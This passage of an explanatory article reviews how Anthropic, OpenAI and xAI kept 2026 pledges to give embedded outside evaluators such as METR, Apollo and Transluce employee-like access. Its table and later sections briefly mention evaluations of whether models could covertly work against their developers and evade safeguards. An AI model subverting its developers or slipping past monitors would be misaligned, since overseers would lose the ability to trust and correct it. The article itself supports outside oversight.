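Open amendments are easier to find, at least when the company publishes the old and new texts together. Google's removal of its list of forbidden applications was an open amendment, although Google was less open about what it had removed than Anthropic was. An amendment can also matter more than a breach. Mistral's missing document probably affects the world less than the decision by four leading developers to weaken their pledges to pause, so counting only broken promises would leave out some of the most important changes.

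The most common outcome may be that it's impossible to verify whether a company kept its commitment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the Seoul summit, using standards drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only 54%. They concluded that vague commitments often make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its word. Most of the argument over OpenAI's pledge could be settled if the company disclosed how much computing power it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used for the work it described.

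## What became of the 2026 pledge to let outside evaluators in?

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had outside evaluators working in its offices on terms close to those Dario Amodei had promised in September. OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators, but on narrower terms than Sam Altman had promised. Elon Musk had praised Amodei's essay without promising anything for xAI. Some of the evaluators have published their own accounts of the terms, so outsiders don't have to rely only on the companies' accounts.

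### What the three leaders said

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." "We" most naturally means the whole industry, though the sentence could be read as a promise that Anthropic will slow down. He explained that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the three steps in his plan.

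That step was to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Amodei also called on governments to require other frontier developers to admit evaluators, which is a public position rather than a promise.

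The second step depends on Anthropic's competitors, because developers in democratic countries would have to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Letting evaluators in is the only step Anthropic promised to take by itself, so it could do that and continue training at full speed without breaking its promise.

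Altman replied the same day, promising "employee level" access at OpenAI too, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Because he adopted Amodei's idea without setting out his own terms, Amodei's description is a fair standard for judging what OpenAI did next. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI similarly said they should have "editorial independence", as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported.

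OpenAI soon added detail, publishing four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix any problems assessors found before the findings were published. Computer security researchers often give companies this time, but without a fixed limit, a company can use it to hold back bad news.

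Musk's reply committed xAI to nothing, so the company's only related commitment is in the White House Accord. The accord's clause on "an independent external auditor or evaluator", quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), does not require xAI to embed anyone.

### Anthropic's first evaluators

Later in September, Anthropic named Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. The choice was awkward because Accenture is also a business partner. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Critics of private auditors compare such arrangements to conflicts of interest in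 accountancy, where a firm may hesitate to criticise a client that also buys its other services.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists the four requirements Anthropic set out for evaluators in October: specialist expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and independence, with no shares in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has a billion-dollar project with the company, so a business it owns does not obviously meet the independence requirement.

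Meanwhile, the companies and the evaluators were arguing about publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control, because they feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

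Anthropic had changed its position by 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources. A week later it announced an agreement with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities and behaviour in AI systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

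These terms come close to what Amodei promised. They exclude customer data and legally privileged documents, which few people would object to. They also exclude model architecture, the models' internal design, which matters more because someone assessing how Anthropic trains a model may need to know how it is built. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share this information after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

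Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which has the highest of the three tiers of access the company is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. In October Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited rights, so Faculty, the first evaluator it named, did not have what Amodei had promised. One team is enough to keep the promise as he worded it, but it then depends on six people from a single organisation.

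### How much METR could publish

On 5 November METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it. The reports are still useful evidence of how Anthropic treats an evaluator that has seen a lot of its internal data.

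METR spent about 11 weeks on the data and interviewed staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself accounted for much of the change. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

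Anthropic was two weeks from its first day of trading, and its chief executive had just told the industry to slow down. It therefore had a reason to suppress these findings from an evaluator, had it been able and willing to do so.

However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the information secret. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement that the redacted evidence supports its conclusions.

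The embedded team may be able to disclose more than the November reports did, because the October agreement limits redactions to categories that the parties fixed in advance. For the November reports, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR told Reuters that the team's report would openly describe its scope, access and other limitations (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). That report will be a better test of the pledge than Anthropic's announcement.

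### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

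According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni similarly said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with such groups could be fired next.

OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the three researchers for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also claimed that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their open letter, but declined to give details. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz,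 the commentator who writes as thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report whose sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The two sides may disagree more about whether the researchers did anything wrong than about what happened. OpenAI denied punishing them for speaking out, but that does not rule out that it dismissed them over what they told METR. Korbak and Balesni say their contacts with outsiders were proper. Nobody outside the dispute can settle this without seeing what information the researchers exchanged with those outsiders and under what rules.

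The dispute matters for the pledge because embedded evaluators learn much from conversations with staff. If employees cannot tell which conversations might cost them their jobs, they will say less, even to an evaluator with broad formal access. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI said in the same statement that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce them in the coming weeks. It announced the assessors, including METR, on 16 November.

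### What OpenAI agreed with its evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce study how AI models behave, while Goodfire makes tools for analysing what happens inside them.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
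| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about unreleased models |

The clearest evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise comes from Transluce, one of these assessors. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December, and states that this is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish what it asked for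 and whether OpenAI agreed, so readers will at least know where the evidence has gaps.

Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. The team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on a pre-approved list, according to the NPR story reposted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

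Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) drew attention to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had said outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to treat the article's tone with some caution, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

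OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the programme plausibly met those commitments. But he pointed out that it did not meet Altman's September pledge, which OpenAI had not mentioned, and he worried that the company was retreating from the stronger promise to the weaker one. A company that has made two overlapping promises can truthfully say it is keeping one, and many readers will not notice that it has stopped mentioning the other.

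The agreements are still an improvement. Apollo will have months, whereas the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. The claims Apollo will examine include one that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Records of real use are valuable because test results may not apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, told NPR it was very difficult to make sure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. If Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 brings the broader access that both sides say they intend, Altman will appear to have delayed keeping his promise rather than abandoned it.

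### What Anthropic reported in November

In his second essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He then proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily, "steps which we hope to formalize over time".

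That wording separates what Anthropic says it has done from what it only hopes to do. METR has publicly acknowledged its work inside the company, so Anthropic is not the only source for the claim about evaluators. The delayed training run also appears in the share prospectus. Anthropic's word is still the only evidence for the 14-day wait before a new model is used in research, though METR's team could in principle verify it.

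"Hope to formalize" is weaker than a commitment to formalize. If Anthropic wrote the evaluators' access into its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would have to publish any change. For now, it could reduce any evaluator's access without amending anything, except for METR's, whose rights depend on its contract.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promised | Ongoing, employee-like access | The same | An outside auditor or evaluator, under the Accord |
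| Contracted | METR's embedded team | Four assessors, with part of METR's work agreed only provisionally | No agreement known |
| Operating by late November | Six METR staff on site, and a narrower review by SecureBio | A first phase, with Transluce due to start in December | Nothing known |
| Funding | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment | Unknown |
| Right to publish | METR needs no approval but must accept narrow redactions | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, subject to redactions and the limits above | Unknown |
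| Duration | No end date known | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Unknown |
| Main open question | Whether METR could insist on staying | Whether later phases will give employee-like access | Whether it has chosen an auditor |

Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic has not delivered "the full promise of employee-like access", because intellectual property gives any company a reason to limit access. That explanation seems right for the exclusion of model architecture. But Anthropic has come much closer to keeping the promise than OpenAI, whose evaluator rejects the description "employee-like".

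### Who could object if the access ended?

If Anthropic withdrew this access, METR would be the obvious party to object. It could do so publicly, but it could sue only if its contract guarantees access for some period, and the public does not know whether it does. Customers and investors would find the pledge as hard to enforce as most safety promises. But if Anthropic kept claiming that evaluators had employee-like access to assess catastrophic risks, it would probably violate SB 53's ban on false statements.

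OpenAI's evaluators have a clearer route for complaints while they are there. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and it has the power to halt a release. But the arrangement lasts only six weeks, and OpenAI can decline to agree to another one without having to withdraw anything.

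Once the annual audits in Illinois begin in 2028, a large developer could still remove its embedded evaluators, but outsiders would audit it every year.

### Should Amodei be setting the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, objects to the whole approach in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its share sale.

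Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. Without such a requirement, he thinks, the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, would eventually apply to Anthropic, he argued, while one earning close to the Anthropic salary would probably be paid with money from people who had invested in the company.

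METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can probably pay its staff fairly well. But it needs the companies to provide access to their models and free use of them, and it can't get that access anywhere else. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. That remains true unless the contract has a term that the public hasn't seen, and more money from donors would not change it.

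Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other developers. In his second essay, in lines Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He also wanted federal law to let states go further in most areas, and did not want it to shield companies that complied from lawsuits. Someone trying to escape oversight would be unlikely to ask for these things. Karpf is more convincing when he says Amodei wants the law to require practices Anthropic has already adopted, which would cost Anthropic less than its rivals.

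The argument for Anthropic acting first is that nobody else was doing so. Amodei calls his strategy of using competition for recruits and customers to influence rivals a "Race to the Top", and the events of the autumn give it some support. Altman matched the pledge within a day, the Accord included a weaker version within three weeks, and OpenAI signed with four assessors in November although no law required it to. But the attack on Hugging Face and the threat of regulation also pushed companies toward outside evaluation, so it is impossible to say how much of this Anthropic caused.

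The same events show the limits of leading by example. OpenAI copied Anthropic's words within a day, but ten weeks later it had adopted only part of the substance, and nobody could compel it to adopt the rest. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests this drawback may be serious.

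Anthropic's agreement with METR weakens OpenAI's excuse that there are no standards for embedded evaluations. Anthropic, a direct competitor, has given six outsiders access to its internal systems and a right to publish that Anthropic cannot veto. Legislators could write similar terms into law, and could also decide who chooses the evaluators, which both companies have so far decided for themselves.
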